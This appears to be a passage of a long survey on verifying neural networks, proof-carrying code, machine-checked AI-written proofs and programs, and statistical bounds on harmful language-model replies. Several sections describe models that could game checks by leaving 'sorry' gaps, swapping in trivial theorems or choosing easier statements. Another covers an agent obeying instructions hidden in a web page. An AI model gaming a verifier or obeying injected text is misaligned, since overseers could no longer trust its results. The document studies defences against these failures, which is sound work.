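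Overall totals from different years are hard to compare because the main track had only 16 benchmarks in 2025, so single benchmarks are more informative. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that α,β-CROWN settled 129 of the 200 CIFAR-100 problems. A year later, it settled 160. On the vision transformers, it went from 125 to 123. The test images probably differ between the years, so a change of two is not meaningful, but the gain on CIFAR-100 looks real.

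### Aircraft advisories and other engineering requirements

ACAS Xu consists of 45 networks, each with 300 neurons in six layers. A network computes a score for each of five advisories, and the system issues the one with the lowest score. The benchmark has ten properties. Four apply to all 45 networks and the other six to one network each, which makes 186 problems.

In 2026, three tools settled all 186 cases. The property holds in 139 of them, and in the other 47 the tools found sensor readings at which the network violates it. Reluplex had spent 110 hours on one property across 41 networks. The 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds per problem, and PyRAT proved each of the first 45 problems on the list in less than three seconds, not counting start-up. Faster hardware presumably explains part of the gain.

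Other benchmarks also take their properties from engineering. The aerospace company Collins contributed networks that estimate how much life an aircraft component has left. Some properties require the estimate to move in the right direction when sensor readings change, and others require it to fall in an expected range. The power-grid networks predict how to run generators, and the tools check that the predictions never break limits on voltage, generation and power flow by more than a set tolerance.

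### Image classifiers and object detectors

The property studied for image classifiers is usually local robustness, with distance usually measured as the largest change to any one pixel value. The CIFAR-100 classifiers sort small colour photographs into 100 classes and have up to 3.8 million weights. VGG-16 has 138 million weights. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of VGG-16's properties, which ranged from allowing changes to a single pixel to allowing changes to all 150,528 pixel values.

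The vision transformers have fewer than 80,000 weights each, yet 77 of their 200 problems stayed unsolved, even though no pixel value could change by more than 1/255 of its range. So the number of weights is a poor guide to difficulty. Transformers contain more kinds of nonlinear operation than ReLU networks do, and a tool needs good bounds for each kind. The benchmark's designers had also removed the images that simple bounds could certify and those that an attack could break. (One lower-ranked tool, ACT, reported all 200 as proved. The scoring accepts such an answer unless another tool produces a valid violation.)

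An object detector locates and names the objects in an image. The benchmark uses a version of the YOLO detector with a much smaller network. It divides a 52-by-52-pixel image into 169 cells and proposes five boxes for each. The property to prove is that, after any small change to the image, at least one box still identifies the same object with enough confidence. The winner proved this in 66 of 72 cases. The property does not rule out extra boxes around objects that aren't there, which could also make a car brake.

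### Training networks that tools can verify

A network's standard accuracy is the share of test images it labels correctly. Its certified accuracy is the share it labels correctly and for which a tool has proved local robustness at a stated radius. An image counts against certified accuracy if the network mislabels it, a violation exists, or the tool runs out of time.

Ordinary training gives low certified accuracy because it discourages neither violations nor loose bounds. Certified training adds the bounds to the training objective. At each step, the computer calculates interval bounds over the region around a training image, works out the largest error those bounds allow, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. The weights gradually move towards values that give tight bounds. Training on the bounds alone greatly reduces accuracy, so current methods combine the error calculated from the bounds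 with the error on attacked images.

One of the new benchmarks in 2026 uses six networks trained by such a mixed method, MTL-IBP. Its designer ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, for up to 1,000 seconds per image. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of small photographs, and TinyImageNet has 200.

| Images and radius | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
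| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Normal | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Normal | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Normal | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

These are among the best certified networks available, but they are much less accurate than ordinary networks, which label well over 95% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. The normal network for radius 8/255 labels 57.19% correctly, and for more than a third of those images the tool either found a violation or ran out of time.

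Of the 60,000 properties, 2,994 timed out, enough to obscure comparisons between networks. At radius 2/255, the normal network has higher certified accuracy than the wide one, 66.04% against 60.28%. But if every property that timed out were true, the figures would be 72.62% and 74.61%, and the wide network would be ahead, so it is not known which is more robust. Ladner and colleagues describe verification time as a growing bottleneck for this line of research, since better training is of little use if the guarantee takes too long to prove.

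For the competition, the designer picked 60 of these properties, favouring the slow ones and including 18 that had timed out. The winner settled 38 of the 60, and Vibecheck settled 33.

### Global robustness

Local robustness concerns one chosen input at a time. Global robustness would require every pair of nearby inputs to get the same label. No useful classifier can meet this requirement literally, because there are almost identical inputs on either side of any boundary between two labels. Suppose the small network from earlier labels an input "fast" when y exceeds 1 and "slow" otherwise. Then y is 1.0 at (0.5, 0) and 1.002 at (0.501, 0), so these two inputs get different labels.

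Athavale and colleagues therefore restrict the property to confident predictions, where confidence is the probability that the network itself assigns to its chosen label. They study two versions, for inputs x and x′ that differ by at most ε in each coordinate and a confidence threshold τ:

- *Asymmetric*: if the confidence at x is above τ, then x′ gets the same label.
- *Symmetric*: if the confidence is above τ at both x and x′, they get the same label.

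The symmetric version is weaker because an attacker may still turn a confident correct answer into an unconfident wrong one. This version therefore helps only if someone handles unconfident answers separately, for example by passing them to a person.

The method, in a tool called TwoSafe, pushes two zonotopes through the network together with a third that bounds the difference between them. Subtracting the first two would give a much looser bound, because it would ignore that the inputs are close. The previous tool handled networks with up to 15 ReLUs. TwoSafe handled a network with 500 ReLUs and 561 inputs that recognises a person's activity from wearable sensors. With ε = 0.001 and τ = 0.6, it proved the asymmetric version in 1.4 seconds. With ε = 0.01 and τ = 0.9, the asymmetric version timed out after two hours, but the symmetric one took 11 seconds.

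TwoSafe also proved both versions for an ACAS Xu network with ε = 0.001. The asymmetric proof took three minutes at τ = 0.99 and nearly two hours at τ = 0.7. The proof is not fully global, because it confines three of the five inputs to narrow ranges. It also doesn't guarantee that the network is correct when it is confident.

### Controllers in a feedback loop

A controller's output changes its next input. For example, a car's network chooses an acceleration, the car moves, and the new speed and distance go back into the network. Verifying each decision separately doesn't show that the car never hits anything, so tools track all the states the system could be in. At each step they bound the controller's output, apply the equations of motion, and check that no state in the resulting set is unsafe. Each step makes the set slightly too large, and the next step starts from the enlarged set,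 so the errors can build up quickly.

ARCH-COMP, a friendly competition, covers such systems. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2026 competition, in which four tools tried 12 benchmarks. In one benchmark, a car follows another that suddenly brakes. For five seconds, the following car must keep a distance of at least 10 plus 1.4 times its own speed. Its controller, a network with five layers of 20 neurons, makes a decision every tenth of a second. All four tools proved that the car keeps this distance, taking between 0.1 and 3.2 seconds. One of them, immrax, modelled the controller as reacting continuously, so strictly speaking it proved the property for a different system.

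Errors build up in harder cases. For one spacecraft approaching another, simulations looked safe, but the set of possible states computed by the tool CORA grew uncontrollably, and no tool proved the property. For a drone that must rise to a given height and stay there, CORA needed 33 seconds and CROWN-Reach almost an hour. JuliaReach succeeded only with a range of starting positions and speeds a hundred times smaller. All the controllers have fewer than about a thousand neurons, and the set of solved problems has hardly changed since 2025.

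Training a controller on sets of states can also make it faster to verify. In a navigation task, CORA took 2.3 seconds to verify a controller trained this way, compared with 412 seconds for one trained in the ordinary way.

These proofs also cover only a few seconds of operation. A neural safety certificate can remove the time limit. It is a second network that marks some states as safe, and a tool has to prove two things about it over the whole bounded state space:

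1. Every state that it marks as safe satisfies the safety requirement.
2. From every marked state, the controller's next action leads to another marked state.

If a certificate is valid, a system that starts in a state the certificate marks will stay safe indefinitely, so nobody has to trace the system's path. The VNN-COMP benchmark merges the certificate, the controller and the equations of motion into one network so that ordinary tools can analyse it. The tasks have only two to six state variables. Of the 12 certificates, six passed and six failed.

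The guarantee depends on how accurately the equations describe the real system. The drone-stability benchmark replaces the equations with a small network trained to imitate the drone's motion, so the 68 proofs apply to that network's approximation of the motion.

### What a robustness certificate means

A local robustness certificate shows that a decision is stable, not that it is correct. A network that labels every image "cat" is robust at every radius. Certified accuracy avoids this problem for test images because it counts only correct labels. But people use networks on new images, and a new photograph will almost never match a test image to within 8/255 in every pixel. Someone could run the tool on each new image, taking seconds or minutes each time, but without a correct label to compare with, the result would again show only stability.

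The distances are also small in practical terms. One VNN-COMP benchmark replaces arbitrary pixel changes with slight camera movements, which do happen on robots. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of the benchmark's 100 properties, but the movements are on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre or a few ten-thousandths of a degree.

Violations can also be misleading. If a tool alters a handwritten 0 until the network classifies it as a 6, the altered digit may look like a 6. In *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, Afzal, Gupta and colleagues estimated how often a domain expert would reject a violation for this reason, using 9 other classifiers for handwritten digits and 13 for CIFAR-10 in place of experts. They treated a label as reasonable if about 30% of the classifiers assigned it. By this test, 6.9% of the violations that α,β-CROWN found for handwritten digits and 1.95% of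 those for CIFAR-10 were not real errors.

Afzal and colleagues then checked the violations for one network of each kind by eye, and the rates rose. They judged 79 of 695 digit violations (11%) and 35 of 615 CIFAR-10 violations (6%) to be acceptable readings of the altered image. (The paper gives 12.9% for digits, which doesn't match its counts.) About nine in ten violations were real mistakes, so robustness checks do find genuine faults. The property is still too strict for ambiguous images. When the researchers allowed any label that was reasonable for the original digit according to the other classifiers, the tool could certify 307 images instead of 294. A larger radius would make the problem worse, because the region around a 0 would eventually include obvious sixes, and a robustness certificate would then prove that the network gets them wrong.

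These problems arguably come from working with images, where no formula defines "looks the same." ACAS Xu and the control benchmarks have explicit requirements. For example, a following car must keep its distance, and nobody needs an expert to interpret a violation. This is why these small networks remain the most convincing examples in the field.

Even so, a direct requirement can differ from the one that matters. An aircraft benchmark in ARCH-COMP requires more than 100 feet of vertical separation at each of ten one-second steps. The benchmark defines a near mid-air collision as also requiring the aircraft to be within 500 feet horizontally, and at the tenth step they are still 15 seconds from losing their horizontal separation, so a flight path that violates the requirement is worrying but not yet a near miss. The requirement also covers every acceleration the pilot might choose, but the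 tools checked only two fixed rules for choosing it. Under the rule that always steers closer to the intruder, the requirement held for one of the four starting climb rates. There is a wider dispute about whether anyone can write down the right requirement for less well-defined tasks, but engineers can at least name and measure the remaining gaps for aircraft and cars.

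## The case for checking each output, whatever model produced it

The most convincing proofs that cover a whole region of inputs are for networks with a few hundred neurons. Language models have billions of weights, and nobody knows how to write down what one should do for every possible prompt. But when a language model writes a program or a mathematical proof, the output is a formal object that a separate program can check against a specification, so the user may not need a theorem about the model. The amount of computation the check takes depends on the output, not on the size of the network. The check would also give the same result for the same output if the provider had secretly swapped the model for a cheaper one.

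Users then have to trust two much smaller things, the checking program and the specification. The checking programs have been reliable so far, and most problems come from the specifications.

### Proof-carrying code

The idea comes from research on operating systems. Application code can run faster inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, but faulty code there can overwrite anything on the machine. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) proposed that the code's supplier attach a formal proof that the code obeys the kernel's published safety policy. *Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) set out the method in detail and proved it sound.

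A digital signature can show that code came from a trusted person or compiler. Necula considered this too weak, because trusted people make mistakes and occasionally act maliciously. The same objection applies to a proof of inference, which shows which model produced an output but not whether the output is any good.

Proof-carrying code works in four steps:

1. The receiver publishes a safety policy. It consists of rules for what each instruction may do, plus conditions that must hold when the code starts and when it finishes.
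2. The supplier computes a logical formula from the code, called the verification condition. If the formula is true, the code obeys the policy. The supplier proves the formula, which is the hard part, and sends the proof along with the code.
3. The receiver computes the formula again from the code that arrived, and checks that the proof really proves it.
4. The receiver runs the code as often as needed, with no further checks.

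Because the receiver recomputes the formula, a supplier cannot pass the check with a valid proof of something easier. If someone tampers with the code or the proof in transit, the check will usually fail, and if it still passes, the code is still safe.

Necula's main example is a hand-written machine-code function that adds up the numbers in a list. The number 0 represents an empty list, and the address of the first cell represents any other list. For every instruction that reads memory, the formula includes the condition that the address is safe to read. The supplier can prove this condition only because the function tests for 0 before it reads.

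However, the policy requires only that the result be an integer, so a function that returned 0 for every list would also pass. That was acceptable to Necula, who wanted to protect the machine, not guarantee correct sums, but it shows that the check covers only what the policy specifies.

### A function and its proof obligations

The supplier in this scheme can be anyone or anything, including a language model. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the specification does describe the right answer. The function reverses the digits of a 32-bit whole number, so 123 becomes 321. If the reversed number is too large for 32 bits, the function must return 0.

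The specification defines the right answer by a rule that works on numbers of any size. Call it rev(c, r), where c holds the digits still to be moved and r the digits already reversed:

- If c = 0, then rev(c, r) = r.
- Otherwise, let r′ be 10·r plus the last digit of c. If r′ is more than 2,147,483,647, then rev(c, r) = 0. If not, rev(c, r) = rev(c without its last digit, r′).

For a non-negative input x, the right answer is R = rev(x, 0). For a negative x, the function reverses −x and puts the minus sign back.

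The program keeps c and r as two variables and moves one digit at a time in a loop. On 123, the pair (c, r) goes from (123, 0) to (12, 3), (1, 32) and (0, 321). To prove that the program is right for every input, the prover needs a loop invariant, a statement that stays true on every pass through the loop. Here it is rev(c, r) = R. The prover then has to show five things:

1. *The invariant holds at the start.* There c = x and r = 0, and R is rev(x, 0) by definition.
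2. *Each pass preserves it.* The loop changes c and r exactly as the rule does. If the next value is too large, the program returns 0, and R is 0 as well.
3. *It gives the right answer at the end.* The loop stops when c = 0, and rev(0, r) = r, so r = R.
4. *The loop stops.* Each pass removes a digit from c.
5. *No calculation overflows.* The dangerous input is −2,147,483,648, because 2,147,483,648 is one too large for 32 bits. The program returns 0 for this input before it tries to remove the minus sign. That is also the right answer, since the reversed number would be 8,463,847,412.

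Claude Opus 5.5, a model from Anthropic, found this invariant without seeing the benchmark's proof and wrote about 150 lines of Lean in two minutes. Lean accepted the third version it submitted.

The acceptance test also has to guard against cheating. Lean lets authors leave a gap in a proof with the word "sorry", and a model that can edit the theorem could replace the theorem with a trivial one. Serbanuta and colleagues therefore require that the theorem match the one their tool generated byte for byte, and that the proof use only Lean's three standard axioms. In *Updates*, the blogger gasstationmanager (2026) recommends a similar routine to newcomers, who would keep the theorem statements in a separate folder and use a program to compare the finished proofs against them.

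### Mathematical proofs in 2026

Leonardo de Moura started Lean at Microsoft in 2013 to prove programs correct, according to *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. Lean's best-known successes have been in mathematics, where the whole output can be written formally.

On 23 November 2026 Anthropic released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that Leslie Valiant made in 1979. It concerns two ways of combining the entries of a square table of numbers. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For an n-by-n table, both are sums of n! terms (the product 1 × 2 × … × n), but the determinant has a shortcut that takes only a polynomial number of operations. Anthropic's theorem is that the permanent has no such shortcut. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that any method using only additions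 and multiplications needs at least 2^(c·(log n)^(4/3)) of them for large n, where c is a positive constant. This grows faster than any polynomial n^k, which equals 2^(k·log n).

*Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the Lean version has about 73,000 lines in 324 files. No mathematician had checked the proof when Anthropic released it. A reader who trusts Lean does not have to wait for one and can read just the theorem's statement and the definitions behind it. OpenAI released its own proof, also with a formal version, about four hours after Anthropic did. *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (Zhang Jiaxin, 2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, reports that the two proofs share some ideas but differ at key steps.

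The disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture in December shows how narrow such a check can be. GeekRadar reports that OpenAI's lead paper uses Khovanov homology to distinguish an exotic sphere from the ordinary one, while the Lean proof instead counts objects called monopoles. The Lean proof settles the conjecture but doesn't show whether the lead paper's argument is right. Kim Morrison, a mathematician who helped develop the theory behind that argument, joked in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* (2026) that without a Lean proof this route might be nonsense. Morrison started a public project to write one and invited readers to have their own AIs work on it.

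### How often models can write verified programs

Most programs are more ordinary than these theorems, but each needs its own specification and proof. Researchers mainly use three systems: Dafny, a programming language; Verus, a tool for Rust programs; and Lean. In Dafny and Verus, the author adds hints such as loop invariants, and an SMT solver tries to fill in the rest. In Lean, the author has to supply the proof itself, which is usually more work but doesn't require trusting a solver.

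Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, popularised the term "vericoding" for generating a program together with a proof that it meets a formal specification. They collected 12,504 specifications and tested nine language models on more than half of them. Each model usually got five attempts per task and saw the error messages after each failure. They also ran DafnyBench, an older test in which the program already exists and the model only adds hints for the verifier. *AxDafny* (2026) improved on the best single model's DafnyBench score with an agent that revises its work over several rounds.

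Two later tests use Rust programs. VeriContest, from May 2026, has 1,007 problems from programming competitions, and Serbanuta and colleagues then attempted all of them in Lean. *AutoSpec* (Li and Wang, 2026) translated 159 Rust programs into Lean and asked eight models to prove human-written specifications.

| Test | What the model writes | Language | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vericoding, September 2025 | Program and proof | Dafny | 67.5% for the best model, 82% for all nine combined |
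| Vericoding, September 2025 | Program and proof | Verus | 30.9% for the best model, 44% combined |
| Vericoding, September 2025 | Program and proof | Lean | 17.9% for the best model, 27% combined |
| DafnyBench, September 2025 | Proof hints only | Dafny | 89.2% for the best model |
| DafnyBench, June 2026 (*AxDafny*) | Proof hints only | Dafny | 92.7% |
| VeriContest, GPT-5.5, one attempt | Proof hints only | Verus | 13.95% |
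| VeriContest, October 2026 (Serbanuta and colleagues) | Proof only | Lean | 100% |
| AutoSpec, November 2026 (Li and Wang) | Proof only | Lean | 73.0% for the best model |

The rows are not directly comparable because some tests require the model to write a program and others supply it, a difference that *P³* (2026) charts across many benchmarks. The amount of feedback matters at least as much. GPT-5.5 got one attempt at each VeriContest problem, while Opus 5.5, the model that scored 100%, had up to three hours and 40 submissions per theorem and could run Lean any number of times between submissions. It proved all 1,325 theorems in about 35 hours for $1,792, and no theorem took more than seven submissions. Better models also explain part of the gain. On a sample of ten theorems, the older Claude Haiku 4.5 proved none, while Haiku 5.5 proved all ten at every effort setting except the lowest.

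Serbanuta and colleagues tested a tool they had built themselves, so the AutoSpec result is a useful independent check. Opus 5.5 was again the best model, succeeding on 89% of the smaller programs and 50% of the larger ones. GPT-6 Sol came second with only 18.9% overall, although it had proved at least nine of the ten VeriContest sample theorems at every effort setting. AutoSpec allowed it just 100 tool calls per program, and the specifications of the larger programs draw on named theorems from the research literature. Verified programming is therefore cheap and reliable for competition-sized problems, given a good model and plenty of feedback, but not yet for longer algorithms.

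All the high scores start from a specification that somebody else wrote. VeriContest also tested whether GPT-5.5 could write the specification from an English description. The model succeeded on 48% of problems, compared with 92% when it had to write the program. When it had to write the specification, the program and the proof, it succeeded on 5%. These scores are for one attempt by a model that newer ones have overtaken, but they suggest that specifying exactly what a program should do can be harder for a model than writing the program.

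### Agents and partly formal outputs

Many outputs are only partly formal. An AI agent that manages files writes free text while it plans, but it acts by calling specific commands, and a program can check each command against rules. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* gives every action a precondition, which must hold before it runs, and a postcondition, which must hold afterwards. The language model proposes actions, but they go ahead only if a small program with Lean-checked rules allows them.

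Suppose an agent may delete a file only if a backup exists. The plan "copy the report to the backup folder, then delete the report" passes, because the first action's postcondition, that a backup exists, is the second action's precondition. If the plan deletes the report first, the checker blocks the deletion, whether the agent made a mistake or followed instructions that somebody had hidden in a web page it read.

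*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* reports a trial of this method in a closed-off file system. The checker blocked 67% of the unsafe actions that the experimenter injected, short of the 95% target but more than the 28% blocked by a list of forbidden text patterns. It did not block any legitimate deletions. The unsafe actions that got through had broken no rule in the checker, which, as with Necula's sum function, could enforce only the requirements that someone had written down. The log showed which rules needed extending.

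The same paper applies certificates to answers in ordinary language. In one of its examples, a medical assistant recommends a drug, and a score shows that 95% of the recommendation has support in the documents the system retrieved. But one claim, that the patient's kidneys work well enough for this drug, contradicts the drug's own label, which was among those documents. A score that counts only support misses this. The paper's method has two stages:

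- *Trusted:* trained models split the answer into separate claims and judge whether the documents support or contradict each one.
- *Proved:* a calculation in Lean adds up the weights of the contradicted claims and blocks the answer if the total exceeds a limit. Another procedure can instead drop the bad claims and keep the rest.

On questions from HotpotQA, a public question-answering benchmark, the method caught every contradiction the experimenter had planted and wrongly blocked 6.4% of good answers. A simpler method based on text similarity had to block 26.6% of good answers to catch all the contradictions. The success criteria were revised several times before the final run, so the experiment needs to be repeated independently.

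The certificate is useful mainly because it shows the user which judgements the guarantee depends on. The framework lists five kinds that it has to assume are correct, such as whether two sentences mean the same thing. If one of these judgements is wrong, the conclusion may be false even though the calculation is correct. The method also cannot detect a false claim that agrees with a false document.

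### When the formal statement is the wrong one

*AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, raises the main objection to this approach. A problem with a Lean proof is more likely to come from somebody encoding the theorem incorrectly than from a bug in Lean.

For example, one task in the vericoding benchmark is to add two binary numbers, and its formal specification puts the lowest digit first. "10" therefore means one, and a correct program adds 10 and 10 and returns 01. A user who writes binary numbers in the usual order would expect 100, so the answer would be useless to them even though the proof was valid.

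In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the assumption that any algorithm for 3-SAT needs time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) points out that the algorithm in OpenAI's Lean theorem is slightly slower than the one in its paper. It is still fast enough to disprove the hypothesis. Both Lean proofs also measured time on a theoretical machine, while the papers described an ordinary computer. Within two weeks a volunteer, Carlos Toledo, had largely closed this second gap with further machine-checked proofs. But people have to read the Lean definition of the hypothesis to judge whether it matches the textbook one.

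Which model produced a proof still matters unless someone independent has fixed the statement being proved. A model that writes both the statement and the proof could, by mistake or on purpose, choose a statement that is easier to prove. In its paper on the hypothesis, Anthropic reports that it relied on AI models to judge whether the printed proof and its Lean version agree, and that this comparison was not mechanical.

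The VeriContest result partly meets that condition. An ordinary program translated 768 of the 1,007 specifications, and Opus 5.5, which also wrote the proofs, translated the other 239. Serbanuta and colleagues then ran the translated specifications on the benchmark's examples and confirmed 658 of them. They could not confirm or refute the other 349 this way. An AI agent reviewed 169 of these one by one and only 40 of another 178, and found no errors.

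*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) raises a different worry, about the written argument that accompanies a formal proof. In one example, a user gives ChatGPT a wrong proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is −1 at x = 0, where the expression is 1. Asked to turn this argument into Lean, ChatGPT used the right factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without saying so, and Lean accepted the result. The theorem was true, but the user's argument for it was wrong. The paper reports similar differences between the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. One written lemma bounds a function using four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean theorem uses five.

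Bastounis and colleagues accept that Lean has established the theorem itself. Their warning is for readers who want to learn from the written proof or reuse its lemmas. They also argue that no algorithm can translate mathematical prose faithfully in every case, because resolving an ambiguity can require solving problems harder than the halting problem (deciding whether a program ever stops). This is a worst-case result, like the NP-completeness of network verification, and people can still agree on what a short statement means.

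The best reply to the mistranslation objection is that statements are usually much shorter than proofs, so people can read them. Anthropic kept the file with its statement about the Exponential Time Hypothesis short for this reason. The reply weakens as statements get longer. *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, from the cryptography company Succinct, reports that its formal proof took one to two times as long as writing the paper, whereas ten times is common. Most of the human work went into the statements and definitions, which took dozens of rounds of review. For a full cryptographic protocol, a person may have to read a thousand lines.

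A specification can also be too weak even if every requirement in it is correct. If the specification for reversing digits required only that the result fit in 32 bits, a program that always returned 0 would satisfy it. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful solutions by hand and judged that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations of the original task. Some models had given trivial answers to trivial requirements. Tests can catch many weak specifications. VeriContest checks that each specification accepts correct examples and rejects deliberately altered ones, so a specification that allowed 0 as the reverse of 123 should fail. These tests can still miss cases that nobody thought to include.

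A proof can also be weak because it models the computer inaccurately. Li and Wang replaced rounded decimal arithmetic with exact fractions or real numbers, which makes proofs much easier. Their proofs therefore show that the algorithm is right, but rounding could still make the actual program go wrong.

A program can also meet its specification and still be unsafe. A criminal could ask for a program that encrypts every file on a disk, and it could come with a correct proof that it does so. Necula avoided this problem by having the program's receiver write the policy. When the person asking for the program writes the specification, someone else has to set the limits that protect other people.

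Most of what people ask language models for, such as a fair summary or a kind reply, has no formal specification. Even the medical certificate depends on trained models to judge what each sentence means. Supporters of output checking can ask for formal outputs where the task allows them, and software alone offers many such tasks. For the rest, a person or another model has to judge the reply, and a proof can at best put an upper limit on how often that judge would object.

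## The case for statistical guarantees

A statistical guarantee puts an upper limit on how often a language model's replies are bad. A proof that bad replies never happen is rarely possible, because that claim is almost always false. At each step the model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the usual formula (softmax) never gives exactly zero, so every text, including every harmful one, has some chance of appearing. Many services drop the least likely tokens before sampling, which rules out some texts, but even with ten tokens to choose from at each step, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible texts of 100 tokens.

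Safety training lowers p, the probability of a harmful reply, but rarely makes it zero, so Nazeri and colleagues set out to bound it. An examiner can bound p by sampling, which works for a model of any size and doesn't require the weights. By contrast, proofs over a region of inputs are hard even for small transformers.

### What a clean run of samples proves

Suppose an examiner draws n independent replies to one prompt, and the judge labels none of them harmful. If the true probability of harm is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The examiner rules out every p for which this chance falls below some small level. The Clopper-Pearson interval splits its permitted error α equally between its upper and lower limits, so the level is α/2. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = α/2 for p gives the upper limit used earlier, 1 − (α/2)^(1/n).

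With α = 0.01, the limit falls from 0.53% for 1,000 clean replies to 0.053% for 10,000. A single harmful reply among the 1,000 would raise the limit to 0.74%. The 99% confidence applies to the procedure, so an examiner who used it on many models would get an interval that misses the true rate at most 1% of the time.

For large n the formula is very close to 5.3/n, so ruling out rare harms takes many samples. Showing that a harm occurs less than once in a million replies takes 5.3 million clean replies, and the judge has to assess all of them. A harm with a true rate of one in a million has only a 0.1% chance of appearing in 1,000 samples, so a test that small can't rule it out. These rates matter for popular services because, at a rate of 0.053%, a million replies would include about 530 harmful ones.

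A clean run also gives a lower limit of zero, so it can't show that the model is capable of harm.

### Adding up the probabilities of harmful replies

Nazeri and colleagues get a lower limit above zero by calculating probabilities instead of sampling. They treat the possible replies to a prompt as a tree in which each branch adds a token. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of the resulting text. The full tree is too large to explore, but exploring part of it is enough to get a lower limit.

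Suppose a model starts its reply with "No" 90% of the time and "Sure" 10% of the time. After "No" it stops 80% of the time, and after "Sure" it goes straight on to harmful instructions 30% of the time. So far, 3% of the probability is known to be harmful, 72% is known to be harmless and 25% is unexplored. The unexplored branches can only add to the harmful probability, so p is at least 3%. This bound is certain because it doesn't rely on random sampling.

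The method counts a whole branch as harmful as soon as its text becomes harmful, assuming that nothing the model adds later can undo the harm. To find such branches quickly, the search favours texts that are fairly likely and whose internal representation in the model resembles that of harmful replies. If these criteria guide the search poorly, the lower limit is weaker but still correct.

The table shows four of the seven experiments. All four used a temperature of 1.0 (temperature controls how random the sampling is) and a choice of ten tokens at each step. Both methods had a budget of 1,000 tokens.

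| Model | Request | Share of samples flagged | 95% interval from sampling | Lower limit from the tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | Ingredients of an explosive, for authorised use | 0 | 0 to 26% | 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Ingredients of an explosive | 0 | 0 to 5.2% | 4.3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Tools for breaking into Wi-Fi | 4.7% | 0.6% to 16% | 5.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Ways to rob a bank | 8.6% | 2.4% to 21% | 4.2 × 10⁻⁹ |

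In the first two rows, only the tree shows that the model can produce a flagged reply. One search also found an unlikely opening token that was regularly followed by harmful replies, a pattern ordinary sampling would almost never reveal. But the tree's lower limits are tiny. For Llama 3.2 3B, the true rate could be anywhere between about one in two million and one in 20. In the last two rows, where flagged replies are common, plain sampling gives a lower limit millions of times higher. The tree is therefore useful mainly for harms too rare to turn up in samples.

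*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of tree to find both a lower and an upper limit on p. It always expands the most probable unfinished text and also tracks the harmless and unexplored shares. In the tiny example, p can't exceed 28%, the harmful 3% plus the unexplored 25%. It calls a prompt "risky" if it can prove that more than 10% of replies violate the requirement, and "safe" if it can prove that at most 10% do.

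Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open models on 300 prompts per task, with system prompts written to provoke bad behaviour. On toxic language, Gemma-3-12B was risky on 281 prompts and safe on one, while Qwen3-4B was risky on 54 and safe on 142. The remaining prompts were undecided. Each prompt took about two minutes. On 50 of the toxicity prompts for Gemma-3-12B, they proved 47 risky with their method and 20 with their implementation of Nazeri and colleagues' method, on a similar budget.

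Even so, a "safe" prompt may get a toxic reply one time in ten. The tool can't easily do much better, because its upper limit on the chance of a toxic reply can't be lower than the unexplored share, which averaged 22% for Qwen3-4B on toxicity. Two dozen sampled replies, none of them toxic, would give an upper limit of 20% with 99% confidence. Sampling takes much less computation to show that harm is rare, provided that 99% confidence is good enough.

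The replies in these tests were also at most 32 tokens long, and the tree grows quickly with length. Many current models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, which would be far too long for the tree. Wadhwa and colleagues sampled the reasoning and used the tree only for the short answer. Of the chains of reasoning whose draft code passed a security check, 22% for one model and 49% for another led to a provably risky answer. In the cases they examined more closely, the draft had stopped before the insecure line.

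### Randomised smoothing

The limits so far apply to prompts that the examiner chose or sampled, but an attacker can change the prompt. Randomised smoothing uses sampling to prove a guarantee that covers every small change to an input, including changes an attacker picks.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, applied it to image classifiers. They add random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to an image many times, run the classifier on each noisy copy and return the most common label. This majority vote is a new, "smoothed" classifier, and the guarantee is for this new classifier only. Suppose the most common label has probability at least pA and every other label at most pB. The vote then stays the same for every change to the image smaller than

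R = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)),

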